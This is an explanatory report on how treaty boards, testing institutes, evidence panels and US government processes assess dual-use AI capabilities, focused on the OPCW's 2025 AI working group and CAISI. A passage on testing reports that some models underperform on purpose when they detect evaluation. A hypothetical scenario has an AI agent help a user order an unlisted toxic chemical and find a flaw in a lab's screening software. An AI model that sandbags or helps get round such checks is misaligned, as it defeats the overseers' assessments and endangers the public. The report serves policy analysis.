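# How expert bodies and institutions assess dual-use AI capabilities

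## Dual-use technology and the bodies that assess it

A dual-use technology can be used for both legitimate and harmful purposes. Industrial chemistry and genetic engineering are long-standing examples, and artificial intelligence (AI) models that can write software or explain laboratory work are a recent one. Governments, treaty organisations and research institutions have set up expert bodies to judge how much such technologies increase the risk of harm. Most of these bodies can only advise, but a few can stop an experiment. Some governments now also test AI models themselves.

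### Two senses of the term

The older sense of "dual-use" contrasts civilian use with military use. Ten Holter and Wolf-Bauwens searched for the term's origin and found nothing earlier than a 1993 passage about weapons of mass destruction (*Dual-use, quantum technologies, and responsible innovation*, 2026). European export law keeps this sense. *Dual use export controls*, EUR-Lex's summary of the EU regulation, defines dual-use items as those, including software, that have both civil and military uses.

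The newer sense distinguishes beneficial uses from harmful ones, whoever the user is. Both senses appear in the National Research Council's *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004), a report from the US National Academies. It gives the arms-control definition but focuses on the problem that the same biology can serve both medicine and bioterrorism. *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge* treats that report as a turning point, after which policy concern moved from the spread of materials and equipment towards research itself. A more recent article, *Awareness of the dual-use dilemma in scientific research*, counts any unethical or malicious application as misuse, "whether in civilian or military contexts".

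The two senses cover different cases. An army that scans its soldiers for brain injury is putting a technology to military use, but few people would call that harmful. A criminal gang that breaks into a hospital's computers does harm without any military purpose. Ten Holter and Wolf-Bauwens object to treating the label as a moral judgment, since it describes possible uses and leaves out the user, the purpose and the setting. Bodies that assess biology and AI mostly use the second sense, and "dual use" has that meaning from here on.

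Governments have not settled on one meaning of "dual-use" for AI. *Double-edged tech*, a 2024 brief from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, found that the US executive order on AI then in force used the term for general-purpose models because of what they might do, such as help with biological weapons or exploit software flaws. The EU's AI Act did not use the term for AI models.

### Why a ban on the technology rarely works

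The Chemical Weapons Convention defines chemical weapons by their purpose, although it also contains lists of chemicals. *What is a Chemical Weapon?*, from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which implements the treaty, explains that any toxic chemical, or any ingredient for making one, counts as a weapon unless its holder keeps it for a permitted purpose, in a type and quantity that fit that purpose. OPCW's *To exclude completely the possibility of the use of chemical weapons* gives the example of a chemical that industry uses all over the world and that attackers have recently turned into a weapon, but that appears on none of the treaty's lists. If the treaty banned only listed chemicals, listing this one would cripple ordinary industry, and leaving it off would keep the weapon legal.

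Biology has the same dual-use problem, and inspectors have less to count. Many of the methods for making weakened live vaccines also have offensive applications, as the National Research Council pointed out, and the equipment and expertise are available worldwide. Its committee called it "futile" to imagine physically restricting access to them, as states do with the material for nuclear weapons. It is also hard for an outsider to tell what an activity is for by observing it. The Soviet Union, an original signatory of the 1972 treaty against biological weapons, ran a large part of its biological weapons programme under civilian cover from that year until at least 1992.

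The overlap is even closer in software, where a program that finds a flaw can help the owner repair it or help an intruder get in. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the AI company Anthropic previewed in April 2026, had found thousands of vulnerabilities and could also develop ways to exploit them. A broad restriction would also hinder defenders, and *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence for governments, treats this problem as central to policy on AI and cyberattacks. The US government has tried to address both uses through Executive Order 14409, which the Federal Register published in 2026 as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The order requires secret tests to identify the models with the most advanced cyber capabilities and directs agencies to help rural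 hospitals and community banks use those models where appropriate.

Governments more often control transactions in dual-use technology than the technology itself. Under the EU rules summarised by EUR-Lex, an exporter of a listed item needs a licence and must name the end user, the destination and the end use. An unlisted dual-use item also needs a licence if the buyer intends it for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI (2021) noted that dual-use controls also cover many harmless transfers, including software for self-driving cars. The controls have a large gap for AI because, as CFG observed, both the EU regulation and the main international export-control arrangement exclude software that is "generally available to the public".

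Regulating an item by its purpose still first requires a technical judgment about how much the item would add to what the buyer could do without it. Officials can seldom make that judgment themselves, so they turn to experts.

### Capability, risk and threat

Capability is what an AI system can do when someone competent prompts and equips it, whether or not anyone uses it for harm. A threat is an actor with the intent and at least some of the means to cause a particular harm. Risk is the likelihood and severity of that harm, which depend on actors, materials and defences as well as capability.

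The usual way to quantify risk is to multiply the probability of a bad outcome by its severity, as Miller and Selgelid do in a passage quoted in *Dual-use decision making*. The result is crude, as they say, but it shows where experts disagree.

Suppose an attack has two steps, planning and production, and an AI model raises a novice's chance of getting the planning right from 50 to 90 per cent. If production succeeds one time in a hundred, the chance of completing both steps rises from 0.5 to 0.9 per cent. If production succeeds three times in ten, the chance rises from 15 to 27 per cent, an increase thirty times larger. A test of the model's planning ability would give the same score in both cases, because it does not measure the chance that production succeeds. It also does not measure how many people would attempt the attack.

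Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 per cent of domain experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols. Some experts nevertheless argue that the need for equipment, regulated materials and complex hands-on procedures would still hinder novices trying to develop biological weapons. Others think that access to such models already makes weapons development somewhat easier than the internet alone does. Experts also disagree about whether the models mainly help novices or people who already have the skills and would now work faster.

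More testing of the same sort would not end this argument. Studies of how AI affects actual weapons development would provide the most direct evidence, but Bengio and colleagues describe these as rare, expensive, and constrained by law and ethics. Governments also classify much of the relevant data. Developers have had to act without an answer, and in 2025 several released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices, which is a weaker finding than showing that the models gave such help.

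### Why general-purpose models are harder to assess

A general-purpose AI model has no single aim for assessors to check, since the same model may write code and explain a laboratory procedure. By contrast, an inspector at a chemical store can identify a substance, weigh it and compare the amount with the owner's stated use, and a committee that reviews an experiment has a written proposal with a stated aim.

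That breadth does not fit the way states have divided up the work. The OPCW's remit covers chemical weapons whether or not AI was used to make them. But CFG could not say whether the OPCW or an AI regulator would act first if a model were found to have a dangerous chemical capability, and it doubted that existing dual-use regulators had the expertise to detect one. A thorough assessment of one model may require virologists, chemists and security engineers, who seldom work in the same institution.

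Models also change faster than assessments do. Bengio and colleagues drew on evidence published before December 2025 and reported in February 2026, two months before Claude Mythos Preview arrived. Besides training bigger models, developers now get much of their improvement from refining models after the initial training and from letting them use more computing power while they work on an answer. The OPCW's temporary working group on AI concluded in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that no single, time-limited assessment can remain sufficient.

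Test results also depend on elicitation, which is the use of prompting, tools and repeated attempts to bring out the most a model can do. Poor elicitation makes a capable model look weak. According to Bengio and colleagues, outside groups have reportedly drawn more cyber capability out of some models than pre-release tests had found. They did it with scaffolding, which is software around a model that gives it tools and organises its work into steps. AI agents, which are models that act with little supervision, can also operate specialised biological design software, so a test of the model alone may miss what the two can do together.

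A test will also overstate a model's ability if the model saw the questions during training. Low scores can also mislead, since models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, and in experiments some have performed below their ability when under evaluation. The tester may then be unable to tell whether a capability is absent or hidden, a problem that chemical analysts do not face.

### Five kinds of body

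Five kinds of body now assess dual-use technology. A treaty science board, such as the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board, advises the organisation that runs a treaty. An experiment-review board rules on individual research proposals, usually inside the institution that wants to carry them out. An evidence panel summarises published research for many governments. One such panel produces the *International AI Safety Report*, and another produced the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). A testing institute, such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the United States or the AI Security Institute (AISI) in the United Kingdom, runs its own tests on models. Executive Order 14409 introduced the fifth kind, a classified benchmarking process in which officials test models against a secret standard.

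| Kind of body | Who asks | What evidence it uses | What it produces | Must anyone obey? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty science board | The head of the treaty organisation | Members' expertise, invited speakers, staff briefings, published research | Findings and recommendations | No |
| Experiment-review board | The researcher or institution that wants to proceed | The research proposal and its safety measures | Approval, conditions or refusal | Yes, where a law, funder or employer requires approval |
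| Evidence panel | Governments acting together | Published research, with rounds of expert review | A summary of what researchers know and dispute | No |
| Testing institute | The government that runs it | Its own tests on AI models | Test results | No, unless a separate rule gives the result force |
| Classified benchmarking process | The US president, by executive order; a developer can also ask about its own model | Secret tests of cyber capability | A decision on whether a model is a "covered frontier model" | No; developers take part voluntarily |

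Only the experiment-review board can routinely refuse approval, and it can do so only locally. The 2004 National Research Council report proposed using this power widely. As the Online Ethics Center summarises the plan, seven types of risky study would need approval from the biosafety committees that already oversaw genetic research at some 400 US institutions. The plan also called for an international forum, because rules for US researchers alone would have little effect.

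The five kinds are roles more than separate organisations, and some institutions fill more than one. For instance, staff of the UK's AISI also serve in the secretariat of the *International AI Safety Report*.

### Advising, testing, setting standards and regulating

These four activities are easy to confuse because they may all concern the same model and the same number. Suppose an institute tests a model and finds that it completes 60 per cent of a set of difficult hacking tasks. A panel that tells ministers this figure is worrying is giving advice, which they may ignore. A standards body might say that any model above 50 per cent should have certain safeguards. That would create a threshold, a level of measured capability at which a stated consequence follows. Regulation begins when the law forbids release without those safeguards and an authority can punish a company that releases the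 model anyway.

In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues divide the functions of international bodies in a similar way. The first group covers research and building consensus about risks. The second covers rulemaking and enforcement, which includes setting standards, helping states to apply them, monitoring compliance and controlling inputs such as computing power. Testing belongs to both groups. Scientists may test a model to understand it as part of safety research, and an auditor could use an identical procedure to check whether a developer has kept a rule.

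One organisation can both advise and enforce through separate arms. The OPCW's inspectors verify that states comply with the Chemical Weapons Convention, while its working group on AI could only make recommendations to the organisation. The *International AI Safety Report*, by contrast, makes no policy recommendations.

Giving an expert body more power does not make its job easier. Ho and colleagues expected a commission that only built consensus to struggle with limited scientific evidence and attempts to politicise its work. They expected an organisation that set standards, and perhaps monitored compliance, to struggle instead with persuading states to join and writing rules that keep up with the technology.

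## How a mandate decides what gets assessed

A mandate is the legal or political text that sets what an institution may examine, for whom and with what powers. Officials turn it into terms of reference, a document that fixes the questions, membership and deadline of a single assessment. Experts mostly answer the questions they are given, so much of what an assessment can find depends on choices made before it began. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a useful example because the OPCW has published the documents that lead from the treaty to its questions about AI.

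### From the treaty to an advisory board

Article II of the Convention covers all chemicals that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm humans or animals through their action on life processes, "regardless of their origin or of their method of production". Whether such a chemical counts as a weapon depends on what its holder intends to do with it, which the OPCW calls the general purpose criterion. The chemical's type and quantity must also fit the intended purpose, a requirement known as the principle of consistency.

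The Chemical Weapons Convention permits the use of toxic chemicals for four kinds of purpose: peaceful work such as industry, farming, research and medicine; protection against toxic chemicals; military activities that do not use toxicity as a method of warfare; and law enforcement, including riot control. A toxic chemical intended for any other purpose counts as a weapon, even if the chemical is new.

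The general purpose criterion therefore applies whether a chemist or a computer designed the molecule. The OPCW working group on AI cites a study in which researchers changed the settings of a commercial drug-discovery model and obtained tens of thousands of molecules with very high predicted toxicity. A treaty doesn't need to list them all, because under the criterion any of them would be a chemical weapon if someone made it for an attack.

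But the criterion applies to substances. Article II also covers munitions and equipment designed specifically for use with them, but a program that plans chemical reactions is neither. The treaty therefore applies to what a person makes with the program, not the program itself. The treaty's lists identify the chemicals that are subject to verification measures. An unlisted molecule can be illegal to make for an attack and still escape much of the routine checking.

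Under *Article VIII*, the conference of all member states must review scientific developments that could affect how the treaty operates. It must also direct the Director-General, who heads the OPCW's staff, to establish a Scientific Advisory Board of independent experts. The Director-General may form temporary working groups to make recommendations on specific issues. A separate paragraph requires the OPCW to consider using scientific advances in its verification work. The organisation therefore has reason to study a new technology if it might weaken the ban or help the inspectors.

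OPCW member states adopted the Scientific Advisory Board's standing instructions in 1997 and amended them in 2004. According to the OPCW's *Terms of Reference of the Scientific Advisory Board* (2011), the board reports on relevant science, advises on changes that states propose to the chemical lists, and assesses methods and equipment for verification. The Director-General gives each working group its mandate, setting the issue and the time limit.

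The person who receives the board's advice therefore also chooses the question, though the board has some influence over the choice. In 2023 it advised the OPCW to consider the opportunities of AI as well as its risks. The OPCW's *Report of the Scientific Advisory Board at Its Thirty-Ninth Session* (2025) records that the board later recommended a working group on the subject and that Fernando Arias, the Director-General, established one.

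### What the Director-General asked about AI

The working group's mandate ran from 1 January to 31 December 2025. Its objective was to understand how AI affects the "object and purpose" of the Convention and to identify risks and opportunities for the treaty's implementation. The OPCW terms of reference named six technical areas and required the group to describe the state of the art in each and the progress it expected in the near term.

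| Technical area | What it involves | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Synthesis and retrosynthesis prediction | Software that proposes how to make a molecule; retrosynthesis works backwards from the molecule to simpler ingredients | Watching for threats to the ban |
| Automated and remote synthesis and production | Robots that run reactions, sometimes for a distant customer | Watching for threats to the ban |
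| Data curation, protection and reliability | Keeping records accurate, secure and usable by AI | The OPCW's own use of AI |
| Property, spectral and data prediction and generation | Estimating a chemical's toxicity, or the pattern it leaves in a measuring instrument | Both |
| Data and sensor fusion | Combining readings from several instruments to detect or identify a chemical | The OPCW's own use of AI |
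| Simulation and training | Practice scenarios for inspectors and other staff | The OPCW's own use of AI |

Arias did not sort the areas this way, and the boundary is not sharp. Sensor fusion serves the OPCW's own work, but it also follows directly from the treaty paragraph on using scientific advances in verification. An office chatbot, which the group considered under the data heading, has a much weaker link to the treaty.

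The group had to answer three questions about each area:

- What can people do now that they could not do before, for good or ill?
- What limits further progress, and which obstacles are likely to last?
- Which non-technical factors could speed up or slow down progress and adoption?

Arias added six questions about the Convention itself. Three follow from the treaty's aims: which red flags might reveal the misuse of an AI system, how industry will change as AI enters chemical production, and which existing guardrails or governance frameworks could help prevent misuse. Another, about which applications were mature enough for the OPCW to use, concerned the organisation's own needs. Arias also asked how AI might affect verification, whether by making cheating easier or by improving inspection, and how the OPCW could promote responsible use.

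The group had a year to answer 24 questions, three on each of six areas and six on the treaty. Arias did not ask it to test a particular model or to set a threshold above which a model should count as dangerous. He also did not ask for an estimate of uplift, which is the increase in a person's chance of completing a task with the AI system compared with the tools they would otherwise use. A question about what people can do now that they could not do before is about capability, and its answer does not give the probability of an attack.

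The questions also didn't cover software flaws, although the group's report mentions cyber threats to chemical facilities as a new security concern. The terms allowed the group to consider other relevant applications, and Arias could send it more questions through the board. In practice, the group kept to developments directly relevant to the OPCW and left speculative ones aside.

The questions also explain why half of the report's sixteen recommendations deal with the OPCW's own verification tools, staff and training, which might puzzle someone who expected a threat assessment.

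### No mandate over the misuse of AI

The OPCW working group stated that the organisation "does not have a mandate to provide governance for the misuse of AI". This is because the treaty's parties are states, and the OPCW checks whether those states comply. An AI company is not a party, so the OPCW cannot license its model or fine it for lax controls. Article VIII lets the organisation request only the information it needs for its treaty duties.

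The lack of a mandate matters before anyone has made a chemical. When a company is selling a planning tool to anonymous customers, for instance, the OPCW may have nothing to inspect.

The OPCW group thought the organisation could still contribute to certification standards that would help prevent misuse in chemistry, and take part in international discussions of AI governance. It also recommended keeping an up-to-date list of companies that offer AI tools for planning syntheses, with special attention to tools that the public can use without an identity check. The OPCW would then explain the risks to those companies and encourage safeguards such as checks on users, filters that block attempts to design prohibited chemicals, and tests for dangerous capabilities before release.

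Another recommendation was to give authorities in the member states a list of signs of misuse, such as unusual patterns of queries. Those authorities have the powers that the OPCW lacks.

Apart from what national authorities do, this programme relies on persuasion. That has a fair chance of working with an established firm that wants to keep its industrial customers. It is much less likely to work with open-source tools, which the group noted people can install and run locally, because no company then controls the user's access.

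### Two US mandates

The US testing institute has a much shorter founding text. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, turned the US AI Safety Institute into CAISI. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* lists CAISI's tasks, which include unclassified evaluations of AI capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons".

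The words "such as" leave that list open, though "demonstrable" narrows it. Lutnick did not define "demonstrable", but the natural reading is that CAISI should prioritize harms that evidence can show now over harms that people expect on theoretical grounds.

Besides hazards, CAISI's mandate covers assessing the state of international competition in AI, looking for hidden malicious behaviour in adversaries' systems, and representing US interests against foreign regulation that the department considers burdensome. CAISI does its testing under voluntary agreements with developers.

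The institute has since changed its name again. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" in government, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The institute's page at NIST, the standards agency that houses it, is now titled *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The list of tasks is almost the same, with "SI" in place of "AI".

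The classified process under Executive Order 14409 covers only "advanced cyber capabilities", according to the order on the White House's website. The lead agencies are the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles signals intelligence, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). None of them works mainly on chemistry or biology, which matches the order's scope. eWeek's *Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking to Vet Powerful AI Models* reports that the NSA's director, working with other officials, decides which models count as "covered frontier models".

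An earlier executive order, from October 2023, also addressed AI's possible help with biological weapons, but Trump rescinded it in January 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for Congress, says the new order focuses mainly on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure. The briefing warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part or if officials draw the criteria too narrowly. The House Republican Policy Committee (2026) stresses that the order creates no mandatory licensing, so a developer can legally stay out.

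### One agent under every mandate

A hypothetical AI agent from a US company can plan chemical syntheses, order laboratory work and find flaws in software. A user in another country asks it how to make a toxic compound that isn't on any of the treaty's lists. The agent writes a plan and orders the synthesis from a remote laboratory in a third country. It also finds a flaw in the software the laboratory uses to check its customers.

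The chemical half of this is plausible. In April 2025 Catharina Müller-Buschbaum, who chaired the working group on AI, told the OPCW board that language models can generate synthesis routes and that automated equipment can then make the chemicals, so the whole process can run without human intervention. She was answering a question, and the board's record describes no experiment to support her statement. The OPCW group's final report was more cautious, saying that such a chain can "in principle" support the synthesis of complex molecules. Remote laboratories known as cloud labs already take orders over the internet and carry them out with robots. The group cites the research institute RAND, which counted 15 such organisations.

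| Body | Planning the synthesis | The laboratory run | The software flaw | What it may do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPCW advisory board and working groups | Yes, as a general technology | Yes, as a general technology | Only if it bears on the Convention | Advise the Director-General |
| OPCW staff and Executive Council | Only as part of a concern about a state's compliance | Only as part of a concern about a state's compliance | No | Ask a state to put things right; alert other states or the UN |
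| National authorities | Yes, under their own laws | Yes, under their own laws | Yes, under their own laws | Investigate and prosecute |
| CAISI | Yes | Could test whether the agent can order one | Yes | Report what it finds |
| Classified process | No | No | Yes, if the developer takes part | Designate a "covered frontier model" |
| Experiment-review board | Only for its own institution's research | Only for its own institution's research | No | Approve, set conditions or refuse |
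| Evidence panel | Yes, from published research | Yes, from published research | Yes, from published research | Summarise the evidence |

The OPCW's advisers could study agents of this kind, but their terms do not entitle them to obtain this one and test it. If the OPCW's staff learned of the case during verification and could not resolve their doubts with the state concerned, they would have to inform the Executive Council, which has 41 member states. Under Article VIII, the Council can ask that state to remedy the situation by a set date, and can take grave and urgent cases to the UN Security Council. The Executive Council needs 28 votes, two-thirds of all its members, for a decision of substance. These steps are all addressed to governments, and the Council has no power over the user, the developer or the laboratory.

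National law has to deal with them. According to the OPCW's summary of the treaty, Article VII requires each member state to pass implementing legislation, and Article IX lets states seek clarification from one another. In US law, *22 USC 6701* (OpenJurist) repeats the treaty's definition of a toxic chemical almost word for word, so the definition would cover a compound that an AI agent had proposed. But this case involves three countries, and each would hold a different part of the evidence.

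Inspectors and police may also be slow to notice misuse. Authorities have traditionally watched purchases of chemicals and equipment, but a user who has a remote laboratory do the work buys neither. The OPCW group concluded that such monitoring may give "only a partial picture" in these cases. The laboratory's records of who ordered what then become important evidence, but the OPCW can only encourage laboratories to check their customers.

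CAISI's mandate covers both chemical weapons and cybersecurity, so it has the best claim to examine the agent as a whole. It would normally need the developer's cooperation to do so. Models with publicly available weights are easier to obtain, and NIST reports that CAISI has assessed one of them, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai. But CAISI's mandate does not let it stop a release.

Officials could designate the agent through the classified process because it can find security flaws, even if they learned nothing about its chemistry skills. If it were brilliant at chemistry but poor at hacking, they would have no grounds to designate it.

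The government can act outside this voluntary process. The Congressional Research Service mentions that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. But this executive intervention did not give any of these bodies a standing duty to assess chemical risk.

None of the mandates in the table requires anyone to test how the parts work together before the agent goes on sale, though CAISI could choose to. A chemist might rate the synthesis plan a modest worry, assuming the laboratory would refuse a suspicious order. A security tester might rate the software flaw minor because it exposes only a customer database. Together, however, the plan and the flaw would let the order through.

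### Narrow or broad

A narrow mandate makes it easier to gather people who know the subject. The OPCW's board can judge whether a proposed reaction is plausible, and it reports to one client. Its authority also comes from the member states, which agreed to the treaty and wrote the board's terms. *Article VIII* of the treaty forbids the organisation's staff to take instructions from any government, and the board's members serve as individuals, so a government that dislikes a finding cannot easily dismiss it as a rival's opinion.

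The disadvantage of this division of labour is that developments relevant to one body can arise outside its field. The OPCW group acknowledged that many of the AI breakthroughs relevant to its work come from outside chemistry, which it called a particular challenge for an organisation of chemical experts. Its answer was partnerships with AI developers and other international bodies. These help the OPCW learn about a development, but they do not oblige anyone to assess it.

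A broad mandate closes some of these gaps but creates new disputes. CAISI's unclassified evaluations and the classified process may both test the same model's cyber capabilities. If they reached different conclusions, outsiders might see only CAISI's.

It also matters whether a mandate covers many hazards or serves many purposes. CAISI benefits from being able to examine chemistry and hacking together. As an assessor, it benefits much less from its duty to promote US "dominance" of international standards. Even if its tests of a Chinese model were sound, a foreign government could reasonably wonder whether that duty had influenced an unfavourable verdict, and might not be persuaded.

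The United States has tried to connect its narrower mandates. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* describes TRAINS, a CAISI-led taskforce of experts from the commerce, defence, energy and homeland security departments, the NSA and the National Institutes of Health. In early October 2026 Trump also announced a "Super Intelligence Force". Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, names the Director of National Intelligence as its head. Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* says its job is to bring together federal efforts and engagement with industry.

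TRAINS looks more useful for a case like the agent because it has access to people who could work out whether the synthesis plan is sound and whether the software flaw would defeat the laboratory's checks. A coordinating body can decide which agency should go first, but someone still has to answer those questions. TRAINS would still depend on the developer's cooperation, and it has no authority over a laboratory abroad.

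## How a treaty's science board reaches its advice

The OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board had been following the use of computers in chemistry for more than a decade when its working group on AI started in January 2025. The group read published research, heard 26 presentations and published sixteen recommendations in March 2026. Its report describes no test of whether an AI system would help someone make a chemical weapon, which limits what the group could conclude about misuse. It had better evidence on how the OPCW itself might use AI.

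### From a passing mention to a working group

The board writes a report on science and technology for each of the treaty's review conferences, and each report has covered AI at greater length than the last. In 2012, according to the OPCW working group, the board noted only that chemical databases were growing and that people were sharing more data worldwide. In 2018 it included a section on big data, informatics and AI. By 2023 it recommended that the OPCW closely monitor AI-assisted chemistry, and Fernando Arias, the Director-General, replied that the spread of AI had been particularly striking.

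In April 2024 Arias brought ten experts, including two board members, to the OPCW for two days. In July he told the Executive Council that he would set up a working group. In October Morocco and the OPCW held a conference in Rabat on AI and the treaty, with 190 participants representing 46 member states. Because Arias had already announced the group, the conference could inform its work but not the decision to create it.

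### The fifteen members

Twelve of the group's fifteen members came from outside the board. Eight of the fifteen worked at universities and two at military institutions in South Korea and Austria. Three worked for companies: Google DeepMind, the consultancy Accenture, and Chemical.AI, which makes software for planning chemical syntheses. The last two came from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology and from CAS, a division of the American Chemical Society that collects and organises chemical data. Catharina Müller-Buschbaum of Accenture chaired the group, and Hajar Mousannif of Cadi Ayyad University in Morocco was vice-chair.

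Arias had asked for people who knew AI, its use in chemistry, its ethics and governance, or how the treaty is run. He did not ask for specialists in terrorism or crime, so the membership was better suited to studying capability than risk.

### A year of meetings

The members split into four subgroups: synthesis and automation, data, prediction and detection, and simulation and training. Most of the questions about misuse went to the synthesis subgroup, led by Michael Kuiper of Google DeepMind. It was the largest subgroup, according to the OPCW's *Summary of the First Meeting of the Scientific Advisory Board's Temporary Working Group* (2025).

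The full group met for three days at a time, in the Netherlands in April and September 2025 and in Shanghai in June, and held regular video calls in between. The European Union and the United States paid for some of these meetings and calls, and China hosted the Shanghai meeting. Invited experts gave 13 of the 26 presentations, members gave 10 and OPCW staff gave 3. The group wrote in its acknowledgements that the outside speakers' perspectives were "the primary foundation for the recommendations", so the choice of speakers mattered a great deal. The board's secretary had encouraged members to suggest speakers.

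By September each subgroup had draft recommendations. According to the OPCW's *Summary of the Third Meeting of the Scientific Advisory Board's Temporary Working Group* (2025), the subgroup leads presented their drafts, the other members asked questions, and the group agreed to go ahead with the proposals and remove duplicates and contradictions over the following weeks. The chair, vice-chair and subgroup leads planned to merge the texts at a drafting meeting before the end of the year and then send the result to everyone for comment.

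The members had aimed for consensus since their first meeting, and the final report presents all its findings and recommendations as agreed by the whole group. It records no votes or dissents. This gives the Director-General one clear position to respond to, but makes it hard to see which ideas the members dropped. In April the subgroup on prediction and detection discussed a permanent AI unit within the board. The OPCW's *Summary of the Second Meeting of the Scientific Advisory Board's Temporary Working Group* (2025) records that the subgroup was still proposing one in June, along with ethical guidelines for AI in chemical security and an international consortium. None of the three is among the final report's sixteen recommendations. For monitoring, the report lets the OPCW use staff assessments, expert meetings, focus groups of the board, or a combination of these.

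### Software that plans a synthesis

Making a highly toxic chemical used to require a lot of tacit knowledge, the kind chemists pick up by troubleshooting and scaling up reactions. The OPCW group found that software can now help find a synthesis route and choose reagents and conditions.

The group inferred from published reviews of synthesis software, and from a paper introducing one such model, that the software lowers the technical barriers to planning. The inference is reasonable, and the sources are good evidence that the software exists and proposes plausible routes. But the group cited no experiment comparing people who had the software with people who did not.

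The meeting summaries describe the software's limits more fully than the final report does. In April the synthesis subgroup called route planning "largely a solved problem". In June it looked at several publicly available tools and found that they mostly point users to routes already in the scientific literature. Finding new routes to complex molecules required more sophisticated software, and an expert still had to judge whether the routes would work. The two views are compatible if "solved" applies only to well-known compounds.

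Ning Xia of Chemical.AI told the June meeting that such software can perform well on routes of up to ten steps but struggles with longer ones. He also showed that his company's program could propose ten routes to known chemical weapons in half a minute. The OPCW summary of his talk mentions no laboratory check of those routes, so the demonstration is not evidence of how many would work.

Stanisław Jastrzębski of the Polish company molecule.one told the April meeting that an estimated 30 to 50 per cent of chemical reactions fail. If each step in a five-step plan independently has a 65 per cent chance of working, the chance that all five work at the first attempt is about 12 per cent (0.65⁵). A skilled chemist can often work out why a step failed, change the conditions and try again. A novice with the same plan may be stuck, which is why the hands-on work matters so much to the argument.

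### Laboratories that need fewer hands

Remote cloud laboratories and self-driving laboratories might both reduce the need for that skill. In a self-driving laboratory, software analyses the results and selects the next experiment. The group drew its evidence on the security risks of cloud laboratories mainly from policy papers by RAND and SIPRI. For self-driving laboratories, it used scientific reviews, which mostly describe how the systems speed up legitimate research in chemistry and materials.

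The claim that automation reduces the need for expertise has less support. The OPCW group wrote that AI and automation may "deskill" complex tasks, relying mainly on a review by Groff-Vindman and colleagues of AI's convergence with synthetic biology. Lessons from biology may apply to chemistry, but the materials, equipment and failure modes are different.

The most direct evidence came from a member of the group, Jason Hein of the University of British Columbia, who described an automated reactor that had enabled a first-year undergraduate to complete a complex synthesis. The machine gave the student feedback, for instance when the mixture was not the expected colour. This was a single student in a well-equipped laboratory, and the OPCW summary includes no comparison with a student who worked without the machine. However, the example concerns a beginner doing chemistry, unlike most of the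 literature on the group's list.

Luke Rogers, of On Demand Pharmaceuticals, gave a similar example in September. His company's software can guide non-experts step by step through making a medicine. In the discussion afterwards, participants noted that an expert still has to design the process first.

The synthesis subgroup was fairly calm about the danger in 2025. In April it did not consider remote laboratories a reliable way to make chemicals, although Müller-Buschbaum told the board that same month that the whole process could run without human intervention. In September the subgroup agreed that cost, safety and the difficulty of scaling up still made human expertise necessary for toxic chemicals, "thereby limiting the immediate risk of misuse". The final report does not repeat that judgment. It acknowledges that automated laboratories are mostly in advanced research settings, but it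 puts more weight on falling barriers. Someone who read only the final report could easily overestimate how worried the specialists had been six months earlier.

### Predicting which molecules are toxic

Drug developers use AI to screen out toxic molecules, and the same models could in principle pick out the most harmful ones. The best-known evidence is the study mentioned earlier, in which researchers changed the settings of a drug-discovery model. The OPCW group also cited work by Luechtefeld and colleagues, whose models averaged 87 per cent balanced accuracy across nine kinds of animal toxicity test. The tests themselves were reproducible 81 per cent of the time on average.

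Those figures suggest that computers can predict some kinds of toxicity well, but a newly designed molecule may still be unstable, hard to make or less toxic than predicted. The synthesis subgroup described laboratory testing as a critical bottleneck and saw a possible advantage in it, because confirming a prediction requires physical work that authorities may be able to notice.

The subgroup on prediction and detection was also concerned that if OPCW inspectors come to rely on AI to identify chemicals, someone who understands the model might design a hazardous substance that it classifies as harmless. The group presented this as a theoretical possibility and described no case of it.

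### Signs that someone is misusing a tool

If a user plans a synthesis online and has someone else carry it out, the evidence may be mostly digital. For the list of indicators that it wanted national authorities to have, the group suggested four to start with:

- getting or making listed or toxic chemicals, or close relatives of them, without a legitimate reason;
- unusual patterns of queries on synthesis platforms;
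- anonymous access to a platform for sensitive queries;
- fast development of new precursors, the ingredients from which a chemist makes the final product.

The OPCW group drew these signs of misuse from the review by Groff-Vindman and colleagues, Slattery and colleagues' broad catalogue of AI risks, and draft US guidance on the misuse of AI models. It cited no trial in which any of the signs had distinguished real misuse from ordinary research.

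That gap matters because misuse is presumably rare. On a hypothetical platform with 100,000 users, ten of whom intend harm, an indicator that catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else would produce about 1,009 alerts, of which only nine would be correct. A toxicologist doing legitimate work could easily set off several of the group's indicators in one afternoon. The group proposed workshops with national experts to develop the list and said the OPCW should keep revising it. It would be sensible to measure false alarms before any authority relies on the list.

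### What the group could conclude without tests

The group saw several demonstrations, but its report doesn't describe any misuse experiment that the group ran itself. The closest thing on the agenda was a case study by an invited speaker, Mariella Steinöcker of the Vienna University of Technology, on how well AI-generated synthesis routes performed for precursors of chemicals recently added to the treaty's lists. The only hands-on trial in the final report was of a respirator adapted for virtual-reality training.

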